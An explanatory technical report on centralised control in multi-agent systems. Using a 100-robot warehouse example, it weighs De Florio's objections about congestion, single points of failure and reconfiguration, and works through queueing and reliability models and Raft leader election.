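# Centralised control in multi-agent systems: congestion, single points of failure and limits to growth

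## What centralised control is and what is said against it

Under centralised control, one controller gathers reports from all the agents in a multi-agent system, decides what each should do, and sends every instruction. The agents can be anything that senses or acts, such as robots, vehicles, programs, language models or people. Other systems divide the decisions among layers of command or among equals. Engineers have argued about the choice since at least the 1980s, when factories began to connect their machines by computer network. The criticisms of central control have hardly changed since then: it slows down as agents join, it stops when the controller stops, and it is hard to alter once it is running. Its defenders answer that it is simple and predictable, and that planning for a whole factory floor requires a single planner with information about all of it.

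### A warehouse with one controller

For example, 100 wheeled robots might carry shelves to packing stations in a warehouse. Each robot senses its position, its battery charge and whether it has a load, and reports these by radio to the controller, which adds them to its record of the whole floor. When an order comes in for a shelf in aisle 9, the controller picks robot 17 because it is the nearest idle robot. The short route is free except for one crossing, so the controller sends robot 17 to fetch the shelf and tells robot 42 to wait at the crossing. Their next reports show whether the commands worked. The robots communicate only with the controller, an arrangement engineers call a star network.

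*Effect of Control Architectures on Automated Guided Vehicle Systems* (So, 1995) divides the controller's work into dispatching (which vehicle takes which job), routing (which path it follows) and traffic management (keeping vehicles from colliding). A common traffic method splits the floor into zones and admits one vehicle to a zone at a time. As early as 1984, Ford's Karmann plant in Germany put fourteen driverless vehicles under a central computer, which gave each vehicle its next instructions at every point along the way, depending on traffic.

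Centralised control brings all reports to one place, so the controller can compare robot 17 with the other 99 before it commits any of them. This single, global source of information is, according to So, the main strength of the form. A 2026 *Europhysics News* table comparing ways to control drones lists predictable behaviour, strong global planning, cheaper drones and easier testing and certification as advantages of central control. For telecommunications networks, *The dichotomy of distributed and centralized control* (2019) adds that operators can set policy in one place and have less work keeping separate copies of the system's state in agreement.

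### De Florio's four objections

In *Quality Indicators for Collective Systems Resilience*, De Florio (2014) discusses resilience, a system's ability to absorb or tolerate change without losing its character. He classes organisations by their control structure: centralised, hierarchical, heterarchical (control among equals) or hybrid. He grants the centralised form one virtue, simplicity, and then raises four objections.

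The first objection is that the controller has to process all feedback one item at a time, so its reactions fall behind as connections multiply. For example, if each robot reported once a second and the controller spent 5 milliseconds on each report, 100 robots would keep it busy half the time and 200 would keep it busy all the time. Reports would start to queue well before that limit, and queueing formulas can give the length of the wait. But a controller with several processors can handle many reports at once if the decisions don't depend on each other. That is usually true of robots at opposite ends of the building, but not of two robots heading for the same crossing.

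De Florio supports this objection with Thomy Nilsson's work on sensory systems. A rabbit's ears have over 100,000 hair receptors, and separate nerve fibres for all of them would crowd out the rest of the brain. In De Florio's retelling, rabbits instead evolved a web of converging and diverging pathways that connects each hair to four neurons. But a shortage of room for wiring is a different problem from a queue of messages. The rabbit also still has a central brain, so if the example bears on central control at all, it suggests that a centre can serve a great many sensors once something along the way condenses their signals.

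Another objection is that the whole system depends on one entity, or on what De Florio calls its "health and conduct". If the warehouse controller crashes, all 100 robots stop, and if it keeps running but sends bad commands, the robots carry them out, which may be worse. De Florio also calls the controller a single point of congestion, meaning that all messages pass through it and its queue delays every agent. This is mostly the scaling objection, described by its effect on the agents.

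His third complaint is that the organisation is hard to adjust and reconfigure, because each new agent needs a new communication line to the controller. This reason is weak, since few systems could grow with less new wiring. A star network of 100 robots has 100 links, whereas linking every robot directly to every other would take 4,950. Shared wiring and radio have since removed most of the difference. The need to rewrite software is a better reason. In *The operation of large computer controlled manufacturing systems*, Upton proposed distributed control for plants with more than about 50 machines so that engineers could rearrange the plant without extensively rewriting its control programs.

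The last objection is that a central controller may be unable to keep up with rapid change. De Florio, drawing on Astley and Fombrun's 1983 work on business strategy, doubts that a single entity could monitor and analyse everything that happens in a turbulent environment, including how events come to depend on one another. Vlad, Graur and Turcu (2021), in *Control Architectures*, describe how this problem arises in manufacturing. Planners draw up the schedule before production starts, and it usually holds for only a fraction of the period it covers before a machine breaks, an operator makes a mistake or material arrives late. Central replanning takes so long that an updated plan is not always possible.

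De Florio concludes that the centralised form suits small systems that seldom need reconfiguring and operate in static, known conditions. This is plausible, but he bases it on concepts and earlier literature, without measuring response times or counting failures, and he gives no number for "small". He makes a qualitative comparison of three ways of organising care for elderly people and presents his main conclusions as conjectures. He also recommends his own design, the fractal social organisation, which repeats one building block at every scale. He supports his claim that it is superior by citing a preliminary evaluation published elsewhere. In *On the Constituent Attributes of Software and Organisational Resilience* (2018), first published in 2013, he had conceded that nobody had yet verified the design's gains in scalability and performance.

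### Layers and equals

None of this counts for much unless the alternatives do better, and De Florio is nearly as hard on them.

Hierarchical control puts layers of controllers between the top controller and the machines. *Hierarchical Control for Robots in an Automated Factory* (Albus, Barbera and colleagues, 1983) describes a tree in which each module has a single superior. The top module plans furthest ahead, and each level below breaks its goals into smaller ones. *A Proposed Hierarchical Control Model for Automated Manufacturing Systems* (Jones and McLean, 1986) sets out five layers, which So lists as facility, shop, cell, workstation and equipment. In the warehouse, ten zone supervisors might each run ten robots, and the top controller would then receive reports from ten supervisors instead of 100 robots.

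De Florio accepts that a hierarchy scales better, but he objects that reports take time to climb through every layer, and that a supervisor that filters out or corrupts part of a report leaves all the layers above unaware. Supervisors see only their own part of the system, so they can draw wrong conclusions, and these errors accumulate as they travel up. Whoever maintains the system also has to understand all the separate relationships between superiors and subordinates. He also considers hierarchies poorly suited to turbulent environments. In *Reflections on organization, emergence, and control in sociotechnical systems* (2014), he adds that every level of a strict hierarchy is a potential single point of failure and of congestion. According to So, however, a broken link disables more controllers the higher up it is. If a zone supervisor failed, its ten robots would be stranded, but the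 other ninety could carry on for a while.

Heterarchical control, which many authors call decentralised, has no fixed superior. Shaw (1986), in *A Distributed Scheduling Method for Computer Integrated Manufacturing*, describes one form of it, with no master scheduler that could fail or become congested. When a manufacturing cell (a small group of machines) finishes its part of a job, it announces the next operation to the other cells. Each cell that can do the work replies with the earliest time it could finish, adding up processing time, its existing queue and the travel time between cells. The announcing cell awards the job to the cell that can finish first.

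De Florio calls this form much more robust than the other two, and easier to extend. However, no part of it has information about the state of the whole system. Central scheduling becomes impractical, local behaviour is not deterministic, and designers cannot easily predict overall performance. Vlad and colleagues call such systems myopic and warn that they can amplify disturbances or even lock up. Shaw's scheme is myopic in this way when several jobs arrive together, because a cell bids on each as though the others did not exist. If it wins more than one, every job after the first finishes later than its bid indicated. To prevent this, Shaw has cells bid only on their preferred job, in periodic rounds, but this slows every assignment.

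Hybrids try to keep the strengths of both centralised and decentralised control. The best known is holonic control, whose units act on their own but also belong to larger units. Bongaerts, Monostori and colleagues (2000), in *Hierarchy in distributed shop floor control*, describe its aim as combining predictable high performance with robustness against disturbances.

### An argument from the factory floor

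Most of De Florio's list was old by 2014. According to a table in Shaw's 1986 paper, the failure of a central scheduler stops the entire system, while the failure of one cell's scheduler disrupts that cell. Shaw also identifies the global scheduler as a bottleneck and claims that a distributed system can add cells without changing its structure, provided the network does not saturate. That condition is sensible, because equals can also congest a shared channel. Dilts, Boyd and Whorms reviewed the succession of control forms in 1991. *Heterarchical control of highly distributed manufacturing systems* (1996) presented control among equals as an increasingly attractive replacement for the conventional hierarchy.

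Critics of centralised control offered more arguments than measurements. Neil Duffie and colleagues, in their pioneering work on heterarchical cells, claimed lower complexity and cost and better fault tolerance. One complaint was that this work had not dealt with how to measure and compare performance across architectures. *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control* warns that a factory that abandons hierarchy also gives up mathematically optimal loading of its machines and clean central tracking of data.

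*Structures generated in a multiagent system performing information fusion* (2025) repeats an older view that central control needs many more communications than holonic control does. Compared with bidding, at least, whether central control needs more messages depends on which messages are counted. Under Shaw's scheme, a single job in the 100-robot warehouse could require an announcement, 99 bids and an award. A controller that already knows where every robot is sends one command, but it needs a constant stream of reports to keep track of them. Central control should need fewer messages than bidding when there are many decisions to make for each change in the agents' state, and more when states change all the time and few decisions depend on them.

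### Information, decision and machine

Much of the debate over centralised control fails to distinguish three properties that a system can have separately. Information is central when one record covers the whole system, decision-making is central when one authority issues all the commands, and computing is central when a single computer does the work. The warehouse controller might have all three properties, but the robots could instead consult a shared central map and still choose their own routes. A strict hierarchy runs on many computers, but Vlad and colleagues class it as both centralised and distributed because each level obeys the one above.

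In software-defined networking, the control software runs outside the switches that forward traffic, in a separate controller with a view of the whole network. *Software-Defined Networking* (2014), a survey of the field, calls a single controller a single point of failure that may also have scaling limits, and recommends a cluster of controllers where availability is critical. This arrangement is usually called "logically centralized", a term that *Building Programmable Wireless Networks* (2013) fairly calls awkward, since what is in principle one controller is actually a distributed system.

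The machines in the cluster then have to keep their records consistent. *A Survey of Controller Placement Problem in Software Defined Networks* (2019) lists synchronisation traffic between controllers as one of the main overheads of using several. *Software-Defined Networking* reports that most distributed controllers guarantee only that an update will reach every machine eventually. Until it does, two machines can have different records of the same floor and could send two robots into the same aisle.

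The objections apply to different aspects of centralised control. A crash is a problem of the single machine, and the obvious remedy is to keep replicas, which are copies ready to take over. Replicas do not prevent bad conduct, because every copy will apply the same bad rule. Congestion comes partly from hardware and partly from decisions that have to wait for one another. Turbulence makes central information go stale, and a faster computer helps only if the reports arrive in time. How hard a system is to reconfigure depends mostly on how tightly engineers have tied the rules for one agent to the rules for the rest, which can be a problem under any of the three forms.

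### What each kind of evidence can test

Mathematical models are the right tool for examining the objections about scaling and failure. A queueing model calculates delay from message rates and handling times, which shows whether sequential processing leads to a slowdown and how suddenly it begins. Reliability models similarly calculate downtime, usually by assuming that components fail independently, which is often doubtful. Neither kind of model provides the message or failure rates for an actual warehouse. Results on computational complexity bound how hard it is to plan for all agents at once in the worst case, and simulations show how much easier ordinary cases are.

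Experiments can isolate the effect of structure by giving similar groups of people, or similar teams of language-model agents, the same task and changing only who may talk to whom. However, the human groups tend to be small and their tasks artificial, and results from current language models may not hold for later ones.

Measurements from working systems can refute the flat claim that centralised control cannot scale, whatever the theory, if they show a central controller serving a very large system at acceptable speed. They don't show that a decentralised system would have done worse, and few measurements exist for systems that failed early. Engineering case studies are the most direct evidence on reconfiguration because they can record what it took to add an agent or change a rule, but engineers choose which cases to write up. Incident reports can show that a controller's failure stopped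 the whole system, and how it did so. They don't give a failure rate, because they leave out the periods when the controller worked.

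## Queueing models: how response time grows with the number of agents

De Florio's scaling objection is that a controller that takes in reports one at a time must eventually fall behind as agents are added. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows when this happens and how badly. Suppose each of N agents sends λ messages a second on average, and the controller can handle μ messages a second. Then Nλ messages arrive every second on average, and the controller's utilisation, the share of its capacity in use, is Nλ/μ. Utilisation reaches 100% when N = μ/λ, and the controller can't keep up with more agents than that for long.

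For example, the warehouse controller might need 10 milliseconds for each report (μ = 100), while each robot reports every two seconds (λ = 0.5). The limit is then 200 robots. If reports arrived in perfect rotation and each took exactly 10 milliseconds, 200 robots could share the controller without any report waiting. Irregular arrivals cause delays well before the limit, because the controller can't recover the time it spends idle.

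### The single-server queue

The simplest model of irregular arrivals has one server, the controller, which handles messages in order of arrival and has unlimited room for those waiting. Messages arrive independently of one another, and handling times vary at random, following an exponential distribution (many short, a few long). Under these assumptions, *Simple queueing models* (University of Bristol, 2012) derives a mean response time of 1/(μ − Nλ), measured from a message's arrival until the controller has finished with it.

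The formula follows from a short argument. If utilisation is ρ, an arriving message finds on average ρ/(1 − ρ) others ahead of it, including the one in progress. Each of those takes 1/μ seconds, and then the new message takes another 1/μ. The sum is 1/(μ − Nλ). In the warehouse it works out like this:

| Robots | Utilisation | Reports waiting or in progress | Mean response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 1 | 20 ms |
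| 150 | 75% | 3 | 40 ms |
| 180 | 90% | 9 | 100 ms |
| 190 | 95% | 19 | 200 ms |
| 198 | 99% | 99 | 1 s |
| 200 | 100% | no steady state | no steady state |

The first 100 robots add only about 10 milliseconds to the response time, but going from 190 to 198 adds 800. Response time depends on the spare capacity, μ − Nλ. Going from 180 robots to 190 halves the spare capacity, from ten messages a second to five, which doubles the delay. At exactly 200 robots, the queue keeps growing, roughly with the square root of time. Beyond 200, it grows in proportion to time.

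By the same arithmetic, a small increase in the controller's speed can fix the problem if someone notices it early. With 198 robots, a controller that is 10% faster cuts the mean response time from 1 second to 91 milliseconds.

In this model, about one response in twenty takes more than three times the mean, so with 180 robots a robot at a crossing will sometimes wait over 300 milliseconds for permission to move. If every report took exactly 10 milliseconds to handle, the average time in the queue would halve, but it would still rise steeply near 200 robots.

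### Bursts and correlated events

In a warehouse, the assumption most likely to fail is that messages arrive independently. Suppose that 100 robots normally send a total of 50 messages a second, and a network fault triples this to 150 for one minute. The controller handles 100 a second, so the backlog grows by 50 a second and reaches 3,000 messages. The newest message then waits 30 seconds. When traffic returns to normal, the controller can reduce the backlog by only 50 messages a second, so clearing it takes another 60 seconds.

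Some 12,000 messages would wait 15 seconds on average, even though average utilisation over the hour that contains this burst is only 52%. At that utilisation, the single-server formula predicts a response time of about 21 milliseconds.

Smaller clusters of messages also increase response time. If ten robots stop behind the same fallen box, their reports arrive together. If all reports arrived in groups of ten, the mean response time for 100 robots would rise from 20 to 110 milliseconds with no change in utilisation. In general, groups of k messages multiply the mean response time by (k + 1)/2.

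When driverless cars need human help, simultaneous demand can far exceed average demand. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considers a future in which automated vehicles do all driving in the United States and remote operators assist them. If each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, the rate at which the robotaxi company Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, then 19,072 operators working shifts could support the whole country. Of the roughly 12 million vehicles on the road at any moment, only about 2,500 would need an operator. But if an emergency lockdown stopped all 147,000 vehicles on Boston's roads at once, that city would need more than seven times the national workforce of operators. Waymo has since had a backlog of requests for help.

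Remote support may still be worthwhile despite Goodall's extreme case. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a support centre where a car asks for help before it reaches an uncertain situation. Software simulates several ways the situation might develop and sends each to a different operator, so one car creates a batch of jobs. Some jobs in a batch may start at once while the rest wait, so the centre has to choose its standard of service. Batches have a "pronounced effect" on performance, but the centre still needs far fewer people than a scheme with a safety driver in every car. The labour saved by pooling operators in ordinary conditions leaves room to pay for some reserve.

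### When the work grows faster than the fleet

So far, the work needed for each message has not depended on the number of robots. But a controller may have to read all N reports before it can issue any commands, for instance because it reassigns every robot in each round. Reading them takes N/μ seconds, which is 1 second for 100 robots and 10 seconds for 1,000. This time grows in proportion to N, with no sudden limit, but by the time the controller has read the last of 1,000 reports, the first is 10 seconds out of date.

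Language-model systems face a similar problem when an orchestrator, an agent that acts as controller, reads a description of every available agent before it assigns a task. *SSR* (2026) measured an average of 0.72 seconds per assignment with 10 agents, 1.17 seconds with 100, 2.42 seconds with 500 and 2.65 seconds with 1,000. A hundredfold increase in agents less than quadrupled the delay, probably because a language model can process most of its input in parallel, but the cost per assignment rose about eightyfold. When a search step first narrowed the list to at most ten candidates, the delay with 1,000 agents was 0.77 seconds and the cost barely changed. However, the search step may leave out the best agent.

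Interactions between agents can make the controller's work grow faster than the number of agents. If it has to check every pair of robots for a possible collision, it must make N(N − 1)/2 checks, which is 4,950 for 100 robots and 19,900 for 200. A controller that can make 10,000 checks a second and has to finish a round every second can manage at most 141 robots. A computer twice as fast would raise the limit only to 200, because doubling the number of robots roughly quadruples the work. Most of those checks are unnecessary, since robots at opposite ends of the building can't collide in the next second. If the controller checks only robots in the same or neighbouring zones, the work grows roughly in proportion to N as long as the zones don't get more crowded. Choosing the best joint plan for all the robots can be much harder than checking pairs, because the number of possible combinations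 of moves grows exponentially with N.

### More processors, and the case for a shared queue

Adding computing capacity shortens a busy controller's response time, but the improvement depends on how the capacity is arranged. With 180 robots and one processor, the mean response time is 100 milliseconds. The formulas in *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) give different means for three ways of doubling the capacity. One processor of twice the speed would reduce the mean to about 9 milliseconds, two ordinary processors sharing one queue would reduce it to 12.5 milliseconds, and two with separate queues would reduce it to 18 milliseconds. Separate queues are slowest because one processor can sit idle while messages wait for the other.

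A rule in *Queueing Problems with Solutions* supports centralisation. If an operator replaces one computer with n smaller ones, each with 1/n of the capacity and 1/n of the traffic, the average time in the system becomes n times longer. Splitting the controller for 180 robots into ten zone controllers, each a tenth as fast, would therefore lengthen the mean response from 100 milliseconds to 1 second. Ten zone controllers that were each as fast as the original would respond in 11 milliseconds, but the improvement would come from buying ten times the capacity, not from dividing the warehouse into zones.

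*On the Power of Centralization in Distributed Processing* (2012) considers many local servers, each with its own queue, and moves a small share of the total capacity to a central server that works on the longest queues. It shows that the average queue then grows exponentially more slowly as the system approaches full load. Simulations with 100 servers agreed well with the theory.

Queues also slow down language-model agents that share computing hardware. *INFRAMIND* (2026) observes that a model that answers quickly when idle may be the slowest choice once other agents have filled its queue. In one of its examples, a task has 30 seconds left, and switching from a congested model to a free one leaves 20 seconds for the agents that work on it next. Whoever assigns the work needs current information about all the queues to make that switch.

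Adding processors helps less when decisions depend on one another. Suppose that 1 millisecond of the 10 spent on each report goes to changing a shared record that only one processor may edit at a time. The record can then take at most 1,000 updates a second, enough for 2,000 robots, however many processors are added.

Batching reports lets the same machine handle more robots. If 8 of the 10 milliseconds per report go on overhead that a whole batch can share, ten reports together take 28 milliseconds instead of 100, and the limit rises from 200 robots to about 714. With only 100 robots, though, the first report in each batch would wait 180 milliseconds on average for the other nine to arrive. Batching therefore slows a lightly loaded controller and is best used only when reports are already queued.

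### Sending fewer cases to the controller

Robots can also settle routine matters themselves and send only a fraction p of cases to the controller. The limit then rises to μ/(pλ). If the robots in the warehouse handled nine out of ten cases, p would be 0.1 and the same controller could serve up to 2,000 robots. But the controller would lose part of its overall record, which was the main reason for having a controller, and the robots would need enough sensing and computing to make decent decisions.

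Another drawback of local handling, and one that is easier to overlook, is that p can change suddenly for all the robots at once. Consider 1,000 robots that normally refer a tenth of their cases to the controller. It receives 50 messages a second, which is half its capacity. If the lights fail, none of the robots can rely on its camera, so they refer every case and traffic rises to 500 messages a second. After a minute the backlog is 24,000 messages, and the newest will wait four minutes. If the controller had instead always handled every case for 100 robots, its traffic would not have increased. Local handling makes a central controller look lightly loaded in normal times. The same would be true of Goodall's remote operators, since each car would handle almost everything by itself.

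### Layers that summarise

A system can condense cases as they move up the hierarchy instead of filtering them. The standard analysis, from economics, is Radner's (1993) *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*. It treats a firm's managers as processors of limited capacity, and judges an organisation by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to turn information into a decision.

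The basic example is adding up 1,000 numbers. A single processor needs 999 additions, one after another. With more processors, 500 could each add a pair of numbers, 250 could then add pairs of the results, and so on, carrying forward any unpaired result. The total would be ready after ten rounds. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, explains that this method still takes 999 additions, so it reduces the time but not the work. The example also assumes that processors take no time to read one another's results. Radner instead adds one step for every message, so parallel work reduces delay but uses more processor time.

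*Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) gives formulas that show how this affects a single centre. In Radner's fastest tree, P managers can condense N items in N/P + log₂P units of time, so 32 managers need 37 units for 1,024 items. In the paper's centralised tree, all the other managers report directly to one top manager, and the time is N/(P − 1) + P − 1. With 32 subordinates, the same 1,024 items take 64 units. With 128 subordinates they take 136, because the top manager has to read 128 reports one at a time. De Florio's objection is therefore correct in this model, since adding subordinates beyond a certain point slows the centre down.

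Radner's tree avoids this by giving every manager, including the one at the top, an equal share of the raw data. Managers at different levels work at the same time, and some report directly to a superior several levels up.

De Florio also argued that errors accumulate as reports climb a hierarchy. Schulte and Grüner examined a version of this problem in which managers compare options in pairs and sometimes discard the better one by mistake. Radner's tree picked the best option more reliably than the centralised tree or a tall, balanced one, because a good option has to survive fewer comparisons when the work is spread out. Adding levels to Radner's tree also improved its decisions. This is evidence against a general rule that layers make errors worse, but the model covers only random mistakes in choosing from a list, not a supervisor leaving something important out of a summary.

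In a warehouse, unlike a list of numbers, new data keep arriving. Van Zandt models a central office that repeatedly divides a resource among shops whose needs keep changing. With 1,024 shops and no layer in between, the office decides on data that are 14 periods old. If 32 divisions each look after 32 shops, the divisions can share out their portions using data only 9 periods old, but the office has to wait for their calculations, so its own decisions rest on data 18 periods old. The total number of operations also rises, from 3,073 to 3,201. Van Zandt also finds that, when managers cost money, the best size for the organisation shrinks as its environment changes faster. This supports De Florio's view that turbulence and size are a bad combination, but in Van Zandt's model the problem also affects organisations with divisions.

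Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, show that decentralising doesn't always reduce delay. A manager can't process new data while reading a subordinate's report. Larger organisations benefit from sharing information and spreading risks, but their decisions use older information at the expense of newer information.

### Fewer links for the same traffic

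A star network needs far fewer links than a network that joins every pair of robots, an advantage that response times don't measure. The gap widens as the fleet grows. Adding a 101st robot takes one more link in the star and 100 more in the full network. A message in the star can also get from any robot to any other in only two steps.

A star network stops being worthwhile when its centre has to handle too much traffic. In *Optimal network topologies for local search with congestion*, Guimerà, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues treated each node as a queue that could pass on an average of one message per time step. Nodes had information only about their immediate neighbours, and messages had random destinations. The researchers kept the numbers of nodes and links fixed and used a computer to rewire the network at random, searching for the version with the shortest search times.

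In networks of 32 nodes, a star was best when traffic was light, and an even network with no prominent centre was best when traffic was heavy. The best design switched abruptly from one to the other, and no intermediate design was ever optimal. Nearly every message in a star passes through the centre, so the centre of a 32-node star would saturate when each node sent about one message every 30 steps. *Search and Congestion in Complex Networks* reports that stars stay optimal over a wide range of traffic until that congestion sets in.

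These results understate how well a star would perform in most engineered systems, because the model gives every node the same capacity. A warehouse operator can put a cheap radio in each robot and a powerful server at the centre, which would move the switching point to much heavier traffic. The model also covers only the search for a route to another node, and leaves out what a controller can do with all the information it receives.

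### What the formulas leave out

Many agents wait for an answer before sending their next request, whereas the simple formulas assume that they keep sending at the same rate however slow the controller becomes. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports that language-model agents using tools send their next request almost as soon as they have dealt with the last response, with a median gap near zero, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for human users. In a multi-agent system, one outside request can also set off a series of internal calls. When the agents work in sequence, the gaps between those calls depend strongly on how long each call takes, as *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, so a slow controller receives requests at a lower rate.

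This feedback stops the queue from growing without limit. Suppose that 300 robots each waited for a reply, paused for an average of two seconds and then sent another report. The warehouse controller would be busy almost all the time, but the mean response time would settle at about 1 second. With 400 robots it would be about 2 seconds. Each robot above 200 would make the system slower and increase the share of time robots spent waiting, but the system would not break down.

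A controller can also handle urgent reports first. Suppose that a tenth of the reports from 180 robots were urgent and could interrupt the others. The mean response time for urgent reports would fall from 100 to 11 milliseconds, while that for routine reports would rise only to 110. Many reports also lose their value when a newer one arrives. If the controller kept only the latest position of each robot, the one-minute burst from 100 robots could never leave more than 100 reports waiting, so the longest wait would be about 1 second instead of 30. The controller can't discard orders or calls for help in the same way.

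The formulas can be too optimistic because the basic model assumes that an overloaded server keeps working at full speed. Real systems may lose capacity as the queue grows, for example when agents resend unanswered messages. *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?* (2023) simulates a queue in which handling time depends on queue length. Throughput rises steadily with the arrival rate until it breaks down at a critical point. The model was inspired by floor space and radio bandwidth, shared resources that robots can exhaust even without a central controller.

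The values of μ and λ have to come from measurements of real controllers, and a limit of 200 robots is accurate only if the 10-millisecond figure used to calculate it is accurate. The formulas also leave out the quality of the decisions. A controller that takes 100 milliseconds to compare all 180 robots is slower than a robot that decides for itself in 5 milliseconds, but it is still the better choice if the comparison saves half a minute of driving.

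## Reliability models: what is lost when the controller fails

A controller with plenty of spare capacity can still break down, and then all 100 robots lose their source of instructions at once. Reliability models estimate the loss, starting from availability, the share of time a component works. If a controller runs for 999 hours on average between failures and each repair takes an hour, its availability is 999/(999 + 1), or 99.9%. It is down for 8.76 hours a year, and if the robots stand still during that time, the warehouse loses 876 robot-hours.

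The same 99.9% could mean one breakdown of nearly nine hours or 526 one-minute stoppages, and the short stoppages would hardly affect a warehouse with some slack in its schedule. The figure is also hard to check. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that cloud services, unlike cars, have no standard reliability evaluation, so a firm that rents its controller from a cloud provider may have little evidence for the figure beyond the provider's own claim.

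### One controller or a hundred

Now suppose that every robot has its own controller, each also available 99.9% of the time, and that they fail independently. Each robot still loses 8.76 hours a year, so the total is still 876 robot-hours. The losses fall very differently, though:

| Time per year with | One shared controller | 100 separate controllers |
|---|---|---|
| at least one robot out | 8.76 hours | 834 hours |
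| three or more robots out | 8.76 hours | 1.3 hours |
| all 100 robots out | 8.76 hours | practically never |

The chance that all 100 separate controllers are down at a given moment is 1 in 10³⁰⁰. In this model, an average of a tenth of a robot is out of action under either design, but the standard deviation is ten times as large with the shared controller because its failure disables every robot at once. De Florio's objection to dependence on one entity is therefore an objection to correlation between failures.

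Whether correlated failures do any harm depends on the work. If 99 robots can cover for one that has stopped, the warehouse with separate controllers might ship every order on time all year. But if the robots form a production line that needs all of them, any single failure stops the line, which would be down for 834 hours a year with separate controllers and less than nine with a shared one.

### Crashes, lost connections, overload and wrong commands

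The simplest failure is a crash, in which the controller stops and sends nothing. When a connection fails, the controller keeps running but can't reach some or all of the robots. A broken radio isolates one robot, while a broken access point isolates a whole zone. The controller can't tell whether an isolated robot has lost its radio or its power, so it has to keep other robots away from that robot's last known position.

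An overloaded controller is running and connected, but its answers come too late to be useful. A spare of the same size would not help, because it would take over the same traffic. Overload does not fit either of the traditional models of failure well. According to Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, academic researchers historically assumed either that machines stop when they fail or that they may do anything at all.

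A controller can also work perfectly and still send wrong commands. If its map leaves out a newly built rack, it will send robots into that rack, and so will a spare controller with the same program and map.

Independently written controllers would be more reliable than identical copies. If three of them each got 1% of decisions wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority would be wrong only 0.03% of the time, compared with 1% for three identical copies. De Florio also recommends diverse replicas to protect against correlated failures. However, diverse replicas are expensive, and their mistakes can still be correlated if the teams that write them all use the same incorrect map.

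A system can also require two independent approvals for each command. If each controller wrongly approved 1% of bad commands, both would approve a bad command only 0.01% of the time. But if each also wrongly rejected 1% of good commands, about 2% of good commands would be blocked. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* studies this kind of problem in organisations whose members make mistakes, and shows, with proof, how to build decision structures that maximise reliability.

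The robots can check commands too. Under VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a voluntary specification from the German car industry association, robots reject orders that are malformed, out of date or impossible to carry out, such as an order to lift a load above the robot's maximum height. These checks do not catch a valid order to fetch the wrong shelf, so the robot will carry it out.

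### How a replica takes over

The simplest protection against a controller crash is a standby, a second machine that receives a copy of every report and command. Its record has to be current, or it might send a robot into a crossing that the first controller had just given to another robot. The working controller sends the standby a regular signal called a heartbeat. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, the standby takes over.

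A missing heartbeat doesn't prove that the controller has crashed. If only the link between the controller and its spare breaks, both will be running and issuing commands. One could clear robot 17 to enter a crossing while the other clears robot 42, causing a collision from a network fault that would have been harmless without the spare.

Majority voting prevents this. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduces Raft, a widely used voting method for groups of servers, typically five. One server is the leader and handles all requests. It records each request in a log, sends the entry to the other four servers, and carries out the request only when at least three of the five, including itself, have stored the entry.

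Each of the other servers waits for the leader's heartbeats with a timer set at random, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds. The first server whose timer runs out becomes a candidate. It starts a new numbered term, votes for itself and asks the other servers for their votes. Each server has one vote per term and gives it to the first candidate that asks, unless that candidate's log is less up to date than its own. A candidate that receives three votes, including its own, becomes the leader.

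Any two groups of three servers out of five share at least one member, and that member can't vote twice in the same term, so two leaders can't win the same term. The overlap also protects the log, because at least one voter holds the latest completed entry and won't vote for a candidate that lacks it. If a network fault isolates the old leader with one other server, the old leader can no longer complete entries. It steps down as soon as it receives a message with a higher term number. In a warehouse, the robots would also need to reject commands from earlier terms to get the full benefit, since an old command might still be on its way to them.

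Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-server cluster and measured how long the other servers took to replace it. When all the servers waited the same time before standing for election, they kept standing at once and splitting the vote, and elections took more than 10 seconds. Adding 5 milliseconds of randomness to the wait cut the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds. With waits of 12 to 24 milliseconds, the average was 35 milliseconds. They still recommend waits of 150 to 300 milliseconds, because with shorter ones the servers can replace a leader that is only slow.

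Adding servers to the cluster can bring back the danger of two leaders. If a cluster grows from three servers to five and the servers switch to the new membership list at different moments, two of the original three could elect one leader while three of the five elect another. Raft therefore has a transitional stage in which the cluster keeps working, but every decision needs separate majorities of the old and new groups.

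Raft also illustrates an advantage of central control. It gives the leader as much of the work as possible, because a leader can order the log without consulting the other servers. The older method, Paxos, is built around servers with equal roles. In a test of 43 students who learned both methods, 33 scored higher on Raft than on Paxos. The methods differ in other ways, so leadership may not explain the whole gap, but Ongaro and Ousterhout argue that electing a leader first is simpler and faster when a group has many decisions to make.

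### What the extra copies are worth

If two controllers are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.0001% of the time, or about half a minute a year. This assumes that either can run the warehouse alone and that takeover is instant.

But both copies can fail together, for example because of a power cut, a bug in their shared software or an operator installing the same bad update on each. If these common-cause failures account for 5% of each controller's downtime, they alone stop the warehouse for 5% of 8.76 hours, or 26 minutes, a year. Separate failures that happen to overlap bring the total to about 27 minutes, some fifty times the estimate for independent failures.

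| Arrangement | Downtime per year, independent failures | Downtime per year, 5% common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 8.76 hours | 8.76 hours |
| Two, either sufficient | 32 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Three, majority needed | 95 seconds | 28 minutes |
| Five, majority needed | 0.3 seconds | 26 minutes |

Three servers that need a majority do slightly worse than two that don't, but the majority rule prevents two servers from leading at once. Adding more servers reduces downtime by almost nothing once common causes account for most of it. Cutting the common-cause share from 5% to 1% would reduce downtime with two controllers to under six minutes, so a separate power supply, or a rule against updating both machines on the same day, could help more than three extra servers.

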